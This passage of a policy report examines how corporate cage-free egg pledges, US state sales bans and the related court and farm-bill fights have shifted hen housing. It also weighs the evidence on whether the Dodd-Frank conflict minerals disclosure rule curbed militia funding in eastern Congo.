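By the campaigners' own count, companies worldwide had met 92% of the pledges due by 2024. According to Bollard and Buckland, only a little over 1,400 of the 2,700 companies with pledges had carried them out by June 2025. Both figures can be true because most companies had chosen 2025 as their deadline. Those that chose earlier dates probably found the change easiest, so the 92% rate was a poor guide to how many of the remaining pledges would be met on time.

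Companies did worse on their 2025 deadlines. Walmart backed away from its pledge first, and Kroger soon followed. Target waited until it could blame bird flu and high egg prices. Albertsons and Marriott kept reporting their progress but quietly removed the promise to reach 100%. The fast-food chain Chick-fil-A also backed away, citing bird flu and "numerous industry dynamics", although Bollard and Buckland say it had made little progress before the outbreak.

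More companies fell behind or withdrew in 2026. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that some companies had reached 100% cage-free, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods fell short of their decade-old promises. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* accuses six global brands of abandoning their pledges, including Unilever and the supermarket group Aldi Süd.

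Multinationals have made much more progress on cage-free eggs in the West than in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release on behalf of campaigners, compares the companies' own figures. The hotel group IHG says that 99.2% of its US hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever says it has finished the switch in Europe and North America. In Asia and Oceania, only 7% of its eggs were cage-free in 2023, the latest year it reports, and it is dropping its global target. In a policy issued in September 2026, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe.

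CoBank, which lends to US farm businesses, argues that market prices override pledges. Johnston's rule implies the same, because a company in effect decides twice, once when it pledges and again at the deadline. When it pledges, protesters are targeting it and it won't have to pay for cage-free eggs for years. By the deadline, the protesters have moved on to another company and the cost is due. The invented restaurant chain gave in at a premium of $0.40 a dozen, but if the premium had risen to $0.60 by the deadline, the chain would save money by breaking its pledge, unless the campaigners returned and applied more pressure than before.

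Bollard and Buckland reply that companies are partly responsible for the prices they complain about. In mid-2025, cage-free eggs cost US producers only $0.19 more a dozen than caged ones. At a Target in Chicago, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen $2.99. In neighboring Michigan, where stores may not sell caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland conclude that supermarkets charge more for cage-free eggs where they can because some shoppers will pay it. They checked only a handful of chains at one point in time, but the Michigan price suggests that a store could stop selling caged eggs without raising the price of its cheapest carton by $1.70.

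They also doubt that cage-free eggs are scarce. In a survey of the 40 largest US egg producers, published in January 2025, 49% expected no shortage that year or the next, and 48% expected only brief shortages.

### Pledges, bird flu, prices and laws

Despite the broken promises, US farmers kept moving hens out of cages. The yearly figures come from the *Egg Markets Overview* of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The July 2026 figure in the table is the cage-free flock reported by USDA (2026) divided by the total number of hens laying eggs for eating, from USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026).

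| Date | Cage-free hens | Caged hens | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 33 million | 282 million | 10.5% |
| End of 2015 | 37 million | 256 million | 12.7% |
| End of 2018 | 60 million | 276 million | 17.8% |
| End of 2021 | 111 million | 219 million | 33.6% |
| End of 2024 | 120 million | 184 million | 38.5% |
| September 2025 | 137 million | 165 million | 45.3% |
| July 2026 | 149 million | 163 million | 47.7% |

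These figures include organic hens. Faunalytics' 6% figure for 2015 may exclude them, which would explain why it is so much lower.

Bird flu is one rival explanation for the rise. The outbreak that began in December 2014 killed about 12% of US laying hens, most of them in cages, and the cage-free share went up partly because there were fewer hens overall. If the flock had stayed the same size, the share at the end of 2015 would have been about 11.8% instead of 12.7%. The outbreak also made caged eggs so expensive that more shoppers chose cage-free ones, and farmers who had to replace their flocks may have switched to cage-free hens. After Sarek accounted for all this, only 0.6 percentage points of the 2015 cage-free share could be attributed to campaigns or other causes.

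Bird flu is a poor explanation for the shift from caged to cage-free hens in the years since. By July 2026 the flock was nearly as large as at the end of 2014, but it had about 116 million more cage-free hens and 118 million fewer caged ones. In the first nine months of 2025, according to USDA, the disease killed a larger share of the non-organic cage-free flock (14.6%) than of the caged flock (11.8%). Even so, by September the caged flock was 9.5% smaller than in January and the cage-free flock was 15.5% larger.

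Prices don't explain the recent growth well either. Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026) reports that retail eggs fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen in the year to early 2026. The cage-free flock still grew by 16%. If companies returned to caged eggs whenever eggs got cheap, farmers should have stopped adding cage-free hens. This evidence is limited, because farmers planned many of those barns years earlier and could pay for them out of the record profits of 2025. But those barns also make the change hard to reverse. At $30 to $40 a hen, housing for the additional 116 million hens would have cost roughly $3.5 to $4.6 billion, and a farmer who has spent that money won't easily go back to cages. When Bollard visited the industry's largest trade show in 2024, nearly all the makers of hen housing said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe.

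State laws are the most serious alternative explanation for the rise in the cage-free share. The share rose by almost 16 percentage points between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, just before California's cage ban took full effect, but many pledges were also due around then. Bollard and Buckland estimate that Walmart, Kroger, Target and four other laggards had each reached at least 25% cage-free eggs, but concede that this may be mainly because seven states forbid them to sell any other kind.

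Britain shows more clearly what companies do without such a law. About 82% of British hens are now cage-free, up from 50% a decade ago, although farmers can still legally use the larger "enriched" cages, which have perches and nests. Egg labels may have contributed to this change, but seven of the ten biggest supermarket chains have stopped selling caged eggs, so their customers can no longer choose them.

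## Laws against cages and the fight to overturn them

Even US chains that have fallen behind on their pledges sell only cage-free eggs in seven states, because those states ban the sale of any other kind. California is the largest of these markets. Its voters and legislators passed three laws over ten years to get from a rule about farms to a full ban on selling eggs from caged hens.

### How a production ban can move cages elsewhere

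Suppose a state bans its farmers from caging hens but lets its stores sell any egg. Caged eggs cost $1.00 a dozen to produce, cage-free eggs cost $1.20, and trucking from the next state adds $0.05. A local farmer has to charge at least $1.20 to cover costs, while a farm across the border can deliver caged eggs for $1.05. The stores switch to the cheaper eggs, the local farmer closes or moves, and as many hens live in cages as before.

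Under a sales ban, the farm across the border must also go cage-free to keep those customers. Its eggs then cost $1.25 delivered, so the local farmer can compete.

A sales ban can still fail to move hens out of cages, because a producer with both caged and cage-free barns can send its existing cage-free eggs to the state with the ban and sell its caged eggs elsewhere. This could have happened in California. Supplying its residents takes roughly 40 million hens, and the country already had 60 million cage-free hens at the end of 2018. But other buyers also wanted those eggs, and producers evidently did more than redirect them, since farmers added another 51 million cage-free hens by the end of 2021, when California's ban took full effect.

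Imports are less of a threat to countries than to US states. Mendez and Peacock found that nearly all the countries in their study produce most of their own eggs. A US state has no border controls and may be next to a state with a large egg industry.

### From Proposition 2 to Proposition 12

Proposition 2, which Californians passed in 2008, required farmers to give hens and some other animals enough room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around. But it applied only to farms in California, and its wording was so vague that some producers complied by switching to enriched cages.

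The legislature closed the import gap in 2010 with AB 1437, which required all eggs sold in the state to meet the Proposition 2 standard from January 2015. Proposition 12 closed the other gap in 2018 by requiring at least one square foot of floor space per hen from 2020 and banning cages from the end of 2021, wherever the eggs came from.

A European Union directive adopted in 1999 banned barren battery cages from 2012 but still allows enriched cages. Germany and the Netherlands set stricter rules, and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, banned all cages in 1992. Because the EU rule leaves many hens in cages, advocacy groups kept asking European food companies for cage-free pledges. Mendez and Peacock count about 800 such pledges covering operations in Europe.

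### How many states have acted

Ten US states have laws or regulations against caging hens: Arizona, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon, Rhode Island, Utah and Washington. Some sources give eleven, probably from a broader count. Vukina and colleagues cite a 2022 tally of 19 farm-animal measures in 11 states, but some of those measures protect only pigs or calves. Amundson and Block (2026), who lead two linked animal protection groups, count 15 states with laws on confining any kind of farm animal.

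Eight of the ten states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, while Rhode Island and Utah regulate only their own farms. Arizona has postponed its ban until 2034, so seven bans now apply to supermarkets. Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days in February 2025, after bird flu pushed egg prices to record highs.

### Effects on housing

Mendez and Peacock also estimated the effect of cage laws in the 44 countries where they had studied pledges. When a country's law came into force, its cage-free share rose by only 0.04 percentage points. But countries that had a law throughout the study had a cage-free share 60.88 points higher than countries that never had one.

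The 0.04 points are the effect of going from no law to having one, because the model treats the law as either off or on. The paper's abstract instead describes them as the effect of each additional year under a law.

| Version of the model | Change within a country when a law takes effect | 95% confidence interval | Gap between countries that always had a law and those that never did |
|---|---|---|---|
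| Curve (preferred) | +0.04 points | −5.7 to +5.8 | 60.9 points |
| Curve, adjusted for missing years | +0.14 points | −3.7 to +4.0 | 58.1 points |
| Straight line | +5.2 points | +0.5 to +10.0 | 63.6 points |

Two invented countries show how both answers can come from the same data. Alpina banned cages long before the study began, and its cage-free share stays at 90% throughout. Borduria never bans them, and its share stays at 10%. The countries differ by 80 points, but neither country's law changes during the study, so their data can't show what happens when a ban begins.

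The 80 points also can't all be credited to Alpina's ban, because a country that outlaws cages decades early probably has voters who care about hens, shoppers who will pay for better eggs, and farmers who had already started to change. The real comparison has the same problem, and Mendez and Peacock warn that a few countries may be largely responsible for its result.

The estimate within countries avoids this problem but has others. Most of the laws in the data come from the EU ban, which took effect in nearly all member countries at once, so the data contain fewer separate events than countries. European farmers also had more than twelve years' notice. If they rebuilt their barns early, part of the law's effect appears in the years before the data count it as in force, which makes the measured change too small. The data also treat a ban on barren cages the same as a ban on all cages, even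 though farmers could comply with a barren-cage ban by moving hens into enriched cages, without raising the cage-free share.

The confidence interval includes both a rise and a fall of more than five points, so the result does not prove that laws do nothing. The data also end in 2018, before most of the US sales bans took effect.

Whether pledges or laws appear to work depends on the choice of model. Pledges have a statistically significant effect and laws don't when the model uses a curve, but the reverse is true when it uses a straight line. Mendez and Peacock have good reasons to prefer the curve, but this is weak evidence for ranking pledges above laws.

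### Effects on prices

*The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California* (Mullally and Lusk, 2018) compared actual egg prices with an estimate of what they would have been without California's first two laws. Eggs cost about 33% more at first, but the difference had shrunk to about 9% by the last six months of the study, in 2016. By then, even with a rule on imports, California had about 35% fewer laying hens than it would have had without the laws.

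Californians paid between $0.25 and $0.73 more for a dozen eggs after Proposition 12's ban took effect, according to a 2023 Purdue University estimate reported by Agri-Pulse. For a person who eats 25 dozen eggs a year, that is about $6 to $18 a year. Woolley calculates that the median voter would have turned against the ban at about $20, just above the top of that range.

The Trump administration has blamed California's laws for much larger increases. The US Department of Agriculture said in *Secretary Rollins Issues Statement Following Trump Administration Lawsuit Against California* (2025) that the state's actions had caused egg prices to skyrocket. But average US prices fell by more than half in the year to early 2026, while Proposition 12 stayed in force. Since the law didn't change, it can't by itself explain why prices more than doubled and then fell back. It may still make a shortage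 worse in California, because stores there can't bring in caged eggs when cage-free ones run out.

### The Supreme Court case

Pork producers brought the most important legal challenge to Proposition 12, which also bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), they relied on the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long inferred from this clause that states may not discriminate against each other's businesses, even where Congress has passed no law.

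The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treats Californian and out-of-state farms alike, but argued that it was unconstitutional because California imports nearly all its pork, so the law in effect regulated farms in Iowa and elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the argument that effects on other states automatically make a law invalid. Many ordinary state laws change how businesses behave in other states, and most of the earlier cases the producers cited involved states favoring their own firms.

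The producers also argued that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed any benefit to Californians. The Court rejected this argument five to four, but the five did not agree on why. Three of them thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the producers pursue the argument in a lower court.

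A state can therefore ban a product because of how a firm in another state made it, if it holds its own firms to the same rule. But six justices accepted that courts may weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its benefits, so courts could strike down a ban that did more damage to that trade. The ruling also left Congress free to override Proposition 12.

### The Justice Department's lawsuits

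In July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California, arguing that a federal law preempts, or displaces, the state's egg laws. The Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970 stops states from adding to federal standards for the "quality, condition, weight, quantity, or grade" of eggs in interstate trade. Preemption also threatens state laws on AI.

The main question in the dispute is whether a hen's housing is part of the quality or condition of her eggs. The department thinks it is. A natural reply is that a caged hen and a cage-free hen can lay identical eggs, so a rule about cages concerns the hen rather than her eggs. Wayne Pacelle, who leads two of the animal groups that joined the case on California's side, told Agri-Pulse that the state laws don't conflict with federal standards for animal welfare on farms because there are none.

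Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the suit in March 2026 without deciding this question. He explained in his order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026) that a plaintiff must have standing, meaning it has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court can fix. The government doesn't sell eggs in California, so it claimed an injury to its sovereignty.

Scarsi answered that a state law in conflict with federal law has no legal force, so its mere existence takes nothing from the federal government. He also reasoned that a preemption clause gives private businesses a right to operate free of certain state rules but doesn't order the states to do anything, so California could not violate it. He warned that if the federal government could sue whenever it believed federal law displaced a state law, an administration could use the courts to attack any state policy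 it disliked.

The decision leaves California's law open to further challenges. An Iowa farmer who can't sell caged eggs in Los Angeles has a much more obvious injury than the federal government, and could raise the same preemption argument. Scarsi also gave the government 14 days to amend its complaint and preserved the existing preemption arguments in case the suit resumed. Agri-Pulse judged the ruling a bad sign for a similar federal suit against Michigan's cage-free law.

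### The farm bill clause

Pork producers also asked Congress to use the farm bill to override the state laws. The farm bill is a package of farm and food-aid policy that Congress usually renews every five years. The House of Representatives passed its version, which included a clause known as the Save Our Bacon Act, by 224 votes to 200 on 30 April 2026.

The clause would give producers of "covered livestock" a federal right to raise and market their animals in interstate commerce, according to The New Lede's *Senate Farm Bill draft leaves out industry-backed provision*. States could no longer impose their housing standards on out-of-state producers. A state's sales ban would in effect become a production ban that binds only its own producers, and the state would face the same problems as the one in the earlier example.

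Section 12006 of the farm bill appears to cover meat but not eggs. The campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* describes a limit on state bans on selling meat, and *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'* (Moynihan, 2026) describes the cancellation of California's pork ban. If so, state bans on caged eggs would survive, but a win for pork producers would give egg producers an obvious model to copy.

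The National Pork Producers Council argues that a patchwork of state laws raises food prices and hurts small farmers most. Some farmers disagree. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer whose organization opposes the clause, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California. If any pork could be sold in the state, he could lose that market.

The Senate Agriculture Committee left the clause out of its bill. The committee first voted the bill down 10–11 before the August recess in a dispute over food aid, Morgan reports in *Farm Bill Stalls in Senate Ag Committee Over SNAP*. It passed the bill 12–11 on 16 September, still without the clause.

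In early December the chair of the House Agriculture Committee, G.T. Thompson, still insisted on some version of the Save Our Bacon clause. Other House Republicans warned that this could prevent any farm bill deal, according to SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026). On 6 December, leaders of both parties on the two agriculture committees released a compromise bill without the clause, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026).

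Congress had not passed the compromise when its text came out. MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026) reports that supporters hoped for a vote before the end of the year. The state bans stand for now, but pork producers have sought this change in several Congresses and can try again.

### How pledges and laws affect each other

A company that has promised to buy only cage-free eggs has a reason to welcome a ban, because its competitors would then have to pay for them too. The dates partly fit the idea that pledges helped laws pass. Companies made most US pledges from 2015 to 2017. Massachusetts voters approved a sales ban in 2016 with 77% support, California followed in 2018, and the legislatures of Washington, Oregon and Michigan passed bans in 2019.

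Californians backed Proposition 2 with 63.5% of the vote in 2008, when few companies had pledged to go cage-free. In 2018, after hundreds of pledges, Proposition 12 got 62.7%. The pledges didn't visibly increase public support, although the comparison is imperfect because Proposition 12 was stricter.

Pledges may have done more to weaken the industry's opposition, since a farmer who has built cage-free barns for Costco has less to lose from a ban. The evidence is stronger that opposition weakens after a law passes. California's egg farmers joined the federal lawsuit to defend the state's rules, and egg producers in Michigan criticized the suit against their state's rules. They had paid to comply and would lose out if caged eggs came back.

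Laws can also make pledges cheaper to keep. Where no store may sell caged eggs, a supermarket that goes cage-free doesn't risk losing customers to competitors with cheaper caged eggs. Target's cheapest cage-free dozen cost $1.70 less in Michigan, which has such a ban, than in Chicago. In the short run, though, a new ban may draw cage-free eggs away from other states and raise costs for companies trying to keep their pledges there.

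By a rough estimate, the bans could account for about half of the cage-free housing in July 2026, when 48% of hens were cage-free. The seven states where the bans are in force have about 23% of the US population, so if people there ate only cage-free eggs, they would account for about 23 of those 48 percentage points. The other 25 points would be eggs eaten in the remaining states, where about 32% of eggs would then be cage-free.

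Before Proposition 12 took effect, between 14% and 25% of the eggs that Californians bought in stores were cage-free. If shoppers across the country would choose them at that rate without any bans or pledges, the 48 points break down like this:

| Source of cage-free housing | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' own choices | 14 to 25 |
| Additional eggs because of sales bans | 17 to 20 |
| Pledges, lower premiums and everything else | 6 to 14 |

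These figures are based on the assumption that people eat similar numbers of eggs everywhere and that the bans cover all of them, which overstates the bans' reach where packaged foods are exempt. The figures for the bans also include eggs that pledges might have made cage-free anyway. Still, they suggest that sales bans have done at least as much as pledges to move American hens out of cages, and that neither could account for the whole rise.

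Mendez and Peacock's model can't separate the effects of bans from those of corporate pledges, because it has no term for what happens when a country has both. They recommend that advocates fund research on this. Large retailers could help by publishing their cage-free shares state by state. If Walmart's pledge had an effect of its own, its cage-free share should have risen in Texas, which has no ban, as well as in California.

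## The conflict minerals disclosure rule

California banned stores from selling eggs from caged hens. In 2010, Congress chose a weaker measure, a disclosure rule, for minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't forbid companies to buy tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from a mine that a militia controls.

### How reporting was supposed to weaken militias

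Many mines in eastern Congo are small sites where people dig by hand, and an armed group can profit from one without doing any mining. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). Militias may charge diggers a daily fee for access and "security", and charge traders and pit managers monthly. UN investigators estimated in 2023 that such fees brought in at least $15,000 to $20,000 a month, assuming at least 100 diggers per mine.

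Advocacy groups such as Global Witness and the Enough Project publicized the link between these mines and consumer electronics and pressed Congress for a law. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in 2009, and a version of it became part of Dodd-Frank, a law mostly about banks.

In theory, a company would find out where its minerals came from and publish what it found. If they came from militia mines, customers and investors would object, and the company would tell its suppliers to avoid those mines. The militias would then lose income, which would put pressure on them to stop fighting.

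The first link in this chain was weak because few shoppers act on such information. The last was also weak because militias have other sources of money. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one border crossing into Uganda. Experts told GAO that minerals help sustain the conflict but are not its main cause.

### What a company has to do

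The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The rule applies only to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States.

1. The company checks whether its kettles need any of the four metals, either to work or to be made. Tin solder in the circuit board would count.
2. It makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire. If it has no reason to think that the tin came from Congo or its nine neighbors, or if the tin came from scrap, it describes the inquiry on a short form and stops there.
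3. Otherwise it must carry out due diligence, which means trying to trace the tin's source and the firms that handled it. In practice every company uses guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.
4. If it still has reason to think that newly mined tin may have come from the region, it files a longer Conflict Minerals Report on its efforts, the smelters it identified and the countries they buy from.
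5. An outside auditor reviews that report.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's procedures follow the guidance and whether the company described them accurately, but doesn't investigate whether money reached a militia. After a court ruling in 2014, the SEC in practice stopped requiring the audit from companies that don't call their products "DRC conflict free". Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven included an audit.

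### From a mine to a phone

Phones contain tantalum in their capacitors, small parts that store electric charge. A miner digs up coltan, a tantalum ore, and sells it to a trader. The trader sells it to an exporter, who ships it to a smelter. The smelter turns the ore into metal or powder for a capacitor maker, whose parts go into circuit boards and then into phones.

Apple is near the end of this chain and does not buy from mines. Apple's *Conflict Minerals Report 2024* (2025) explains that suppliers must fill in the standard questionnaire, which lets Apple map the chain back to the smelters and sometimes further. The smelters are the chokepoint because there are far fewer of them than mines or suppliers. Apple identified 234 smelters and refiners for 2024, while a Congolese official put the number of mines for the four minerals at 4,000 to 5,000 in that country alone, and a large company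 may have about 1,000 suppliers.

Smelters are the last practical place to check where ore came from. Tin, tantalum and tungsten leave the mine with bits of surrounding rock that can help identify their origin. A smelter removes the rock and may combine ore from several countries.

Smelter audits are separate from the audits of company reports. In one widely used program, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, independent assessors examine how a smelter manages its purchases and where it buys. The program lists the smelters that meet its standard, and manufacturers compare the list with the names their suppliers gave them. A smelter that falls short gets a plan for correcting the problem. Apple says it works through its suppliers to end relationships with smelters that can't or won't meet Apple's standards. It has directed the removal of 203 smelters and refiners since 2009, though some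 may have returned.

Apple reported that all 234 smelters and refiners in its supply chain took part in audit programs in 2024, the tenth year in a row it reported full participation. In its latest progress report, Apple (2026) counts 230 audits of smelters, refiners and other materials processors. But its definition of participation includes smelters that have only agreed to take part, so full participation doesn't mean that every smelter passed an audit.

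An audit can also miss smuggled ore if the paperwork looks right. Smelters often rely on schemes in which someone at an approved mine bags the ore and attaches a numbered tag. In 2022 Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let people tag ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, as if it came from approved ones. An auditor who checks the tags at a smelter thousands of miles away may find nothing wrong.

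Even an accurate audit of a smelter may not show where the metal in a particular phone came from. Suppose a smelter buys 80 tonnes of ore from Brazil and 20 tonnes from Rwanda, and sells metal to fifty customers. It reports both countries to all fifty, and none of them can tell whose parts contain the Rwandan metal. Apple says this is why it cannot always determine where the metals in its products came from.

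In June 2024, as fighting spread, Apple told its suppliers to stop sourcing the four metals from Congo and Rwanda. Apple's *Specialized Disclosure Report* (2026) finds "no reasonable basis" for concluding that any smelter in its supply chain at the end of 2025 had financed or benefited armed groups in the region. But in a lawsuit filed in November 2025, the group International Rights Advocates claimed that three Chinese smelters had processed coltan smuggled through Rwanda after armed groups seized mines in Congo, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use*. These are allegations, but smuggling on that route is well documented.

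The mines at Rubaya, which M23 has occupied since April 2024, produce about 15% of the world's coltan, according to a Global Witness statement published by allAfrica (2026). In an earlier investigation, also on allAfrica (2026), Global Witness set out to trace more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan and concluded that some was entering consumer products despite the industry's checks. In allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Amnesty International accuses M23 fighters of abusing miners and trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda.

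### What companies learned about their minerals

In 2014, 1,321 companies filed reports. The number fell every year to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attribute the decline partly to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. Some industry sources told GAO that companies may also have stopped filing because they no longer expected a penalty.

GAO read a random sample of 100 reports from 2023 to find out what the companies had learned. The table compares the results of the companies' first inquiries, the second step above, with those from 2015. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

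| Result of the first inquiry | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbor | 29% | 47% |
| Minerals came from elsewhere | 19% | 15% |
| Minerals came from scrap or recycling | 1% | 1% |
| Could not determine | 42% | 33% |
| No clear answer | 9% | 4% |

Companies improved at this stage, and more of them acknowledged a possible link to the region. About 94% went on to due diligence, but an estimated 62% of those still could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbors.

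Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. Yet when a Belgian research institute visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023, it found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of small tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of small gold sites. Someone must have bought some of the ore from those sites. The companies that reported no benefit to armed groups may have been right about their own suppliers, but a reader could not tell from the companies' reports how common the problem was.

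The questionnaires are one weak point. About 42% of the companies that surveyed their suppliers did not get answers from all of them, and 43% of all companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Many suppliers also list every smelter they use for any customer, so a kettle maker may receive the names of smelters whose tin is not in its kettles.

### Violence after the law

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared the territories most exposed to the law with less exposed ones, month by month, from July 2004 to December 2022. In simplified form, the model was:

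*violence* = *β* × (*exposed* × *after*) + territory effect + month effect + other factors + error

Here *exposed* is 1 for the territories the law was most likely to affect, and *after* is 1 from July 2010, when Congress passed it. The territory and month effects play the same role as the country and year effects in Mendez and Peacock's model of cage-free pledges. The other factors include mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. If the law worked as intended, *β* should be negative.

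Violence spread in exposed territories with small gold mines. For an average territory of this kind, the likelihood of at least one violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95%, depending on the version of the model. A territory that previously had violence in 10% of months would now have it in about 14% to 20%.

GAO used another method for eight neighboring countries. To estimate how much violence each would have had without the law, it combined data from other countries into an artificial version whose past violence closely matched the real country's. Through August 2015, the rule seemed to make no difference.

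GAO based its analysis on four peer-reviewed studies: Parker and Vadheim (2017), Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), Bloem (2023), and Baik and colleagues (2024). The table gives GAO's summary of their main results.

| Study | Main results |
|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Before 2013, armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians; battles may have shifted toward gold mines |
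| Stoop and colleagues | Battles, looting and violence against civilians increased in territories with an average number of gold mines |
| Bloem | The probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016; tin, tantalum and tungsten mines had 42% to 51% fewer workers |
| Baik and colleagues | After companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines |

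*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compares infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those in other villages, before and after the law. It estimates that the law raised the probability of infant death by at least 143%. It also finds suggestive evidence that mothers were getting less health care, perhaps because families had lost their income from mining. The size of the estimate calls for some caution, since infant deaths are rare enough that a modest number of additional ones can produce a large percentage increase.

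The law could have done this damage through a boycott. Suppose a smelter can buy tantalum ore for $100 a kilogram from Australia or $95 from a Congolese mine that no militia controls, but has to spend $8 a kilogram to prove that the mine is militia-free. The Australian ore is now cheaper, so the smelter stops buying from Congo altogether. The militia-free mine loses its customer, just as the militia's mine does, and its miners lose their jobs. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one.

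Bloem suggests that some of the miners who lost work joined militias. Parker and Vadheim suggest that militias driven from the mines turned to looting to replace the income. A militia that taxes a mine has some reason to keep the miners working, but one passing through a village has no such reason.

Militias could also turn to gold, which is easy to carry, melt and separate from its rock. Most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule doesn't reach. Legal export is also expensive, which gives even honest traders a reason to smuggle. The advocacy group IMPACT estimated that exporting and transporting gold from small mines costs 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province.

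### How much the law was to blame

The SEC disputed GAO's findings. It argued that the statistical analysis was flawed and that GAO had wrongly inferred causation and left out studies with different conclusions. It also objected that GAO blamed the SEC's rule for effects of the law itself, since the analysis starts in 2010 and the rule dates from 2012.

GAO replied that companies and governments began to react as soon as the law passed, and that it had excluded only studies that were irrelevant or did not meet its standards. It also changed parts of the model in response to the SEC's comments, and the main results held. The complaint about dates seems unimportant for deciding whether to copy the law, because people will anticipate the details of any disclosure law a legislature passes.

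A more serious problem is that Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. GAO and the earlier studies used those provinces to help define which territories were exposed to the US law. The two measures therefore hit many of the same places within months of each other, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects. The ban may have caused some of the lost jobs and early looting. The president might not have imposed it without American pressure, but that wouldn't show that corporate reports caused the harm.

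The ban is a less convincing explanation for violence a decade later. The wars also changed, with battles in eastern Congo rising from 277 in 2016 to 1,450 in 2021 as two militias grew stronger and M23 reappeared. Local politics and neighboring governments had much to do with this. GAO reached the same conclusion when it tested a shorter period. Its data come partly from news reports and local observers, who can miss events in remote places.

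Defenders of the rule have better evidence on tin, tantalum and tungsten than on gold. In 2017 the US State Department reported that tracing schemes had led to reforms that reduced the presence of armed groups around these mines. A 2020 study found that households near mines with such schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, although they did not report feeling safer. The results from Baik and colleagues are similar. But the gains were fragile. In December 2023, UN investigators reported that the checks on these minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, the province that contains Rubaya.

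The different results for gold and the other three metals are probably the best evidence that the law had an effect. Companies had some success tracing the three metals, and conflict seems to have moved away from those mines for a time. But companies could rarely trace gold, and violence around gold mines increased. The finding that the rule did not bring peace is much more certain than any estimate of how much violence it caused.

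### How enforcement weakened

The rule originally required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to describe their own products in those words violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The court upheld most of the rule, so companies still had to investigate and report, but they no longer had to use the label whose stigma was supposed to put pressure on them. Laws that make companies label their own AI systems as unsafe or unsupervised might face the same objection.

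SEC staff went further in April 2017, after the final judgment in the case. They said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that described only its first inquiry and left out its due diligence, even if the rule required it. The statement doesn't bind the commissioners, who could still act against such a company. It was meant to be temporary but remains in place.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), most companies still file the longer report, out of habit and uncertainty about what the 2017 statement allows. Business customers also help keep the system going. An industry source told GAO that companies continue to report because they fear losing business, and many private companies collect the same data because their customers ask for it. Some states have also tied their purchasing to the rule.

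Apple has used the exemption. For 2024 it filed a ten-page Conflict Minerals Report that gave the number of smelters and listed the countries of origin. For 2025 it filed only the short form, citing the 2017 statement. It still describes its audits and publishes other material about its supply chain, but the filing no longer contains the number or the list. If a company this prominent can do this without trouble, others will probably follow.

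*Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, suggested that the reports due that year might be the last. They were not, and on June 2, 2026, a day after the next deadline, two senior House Republicans asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. Their letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026) cites GAO's findings and an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. If that estimate covers only the first year, it comes to roughly $540,000 and 4,500 hours per company.

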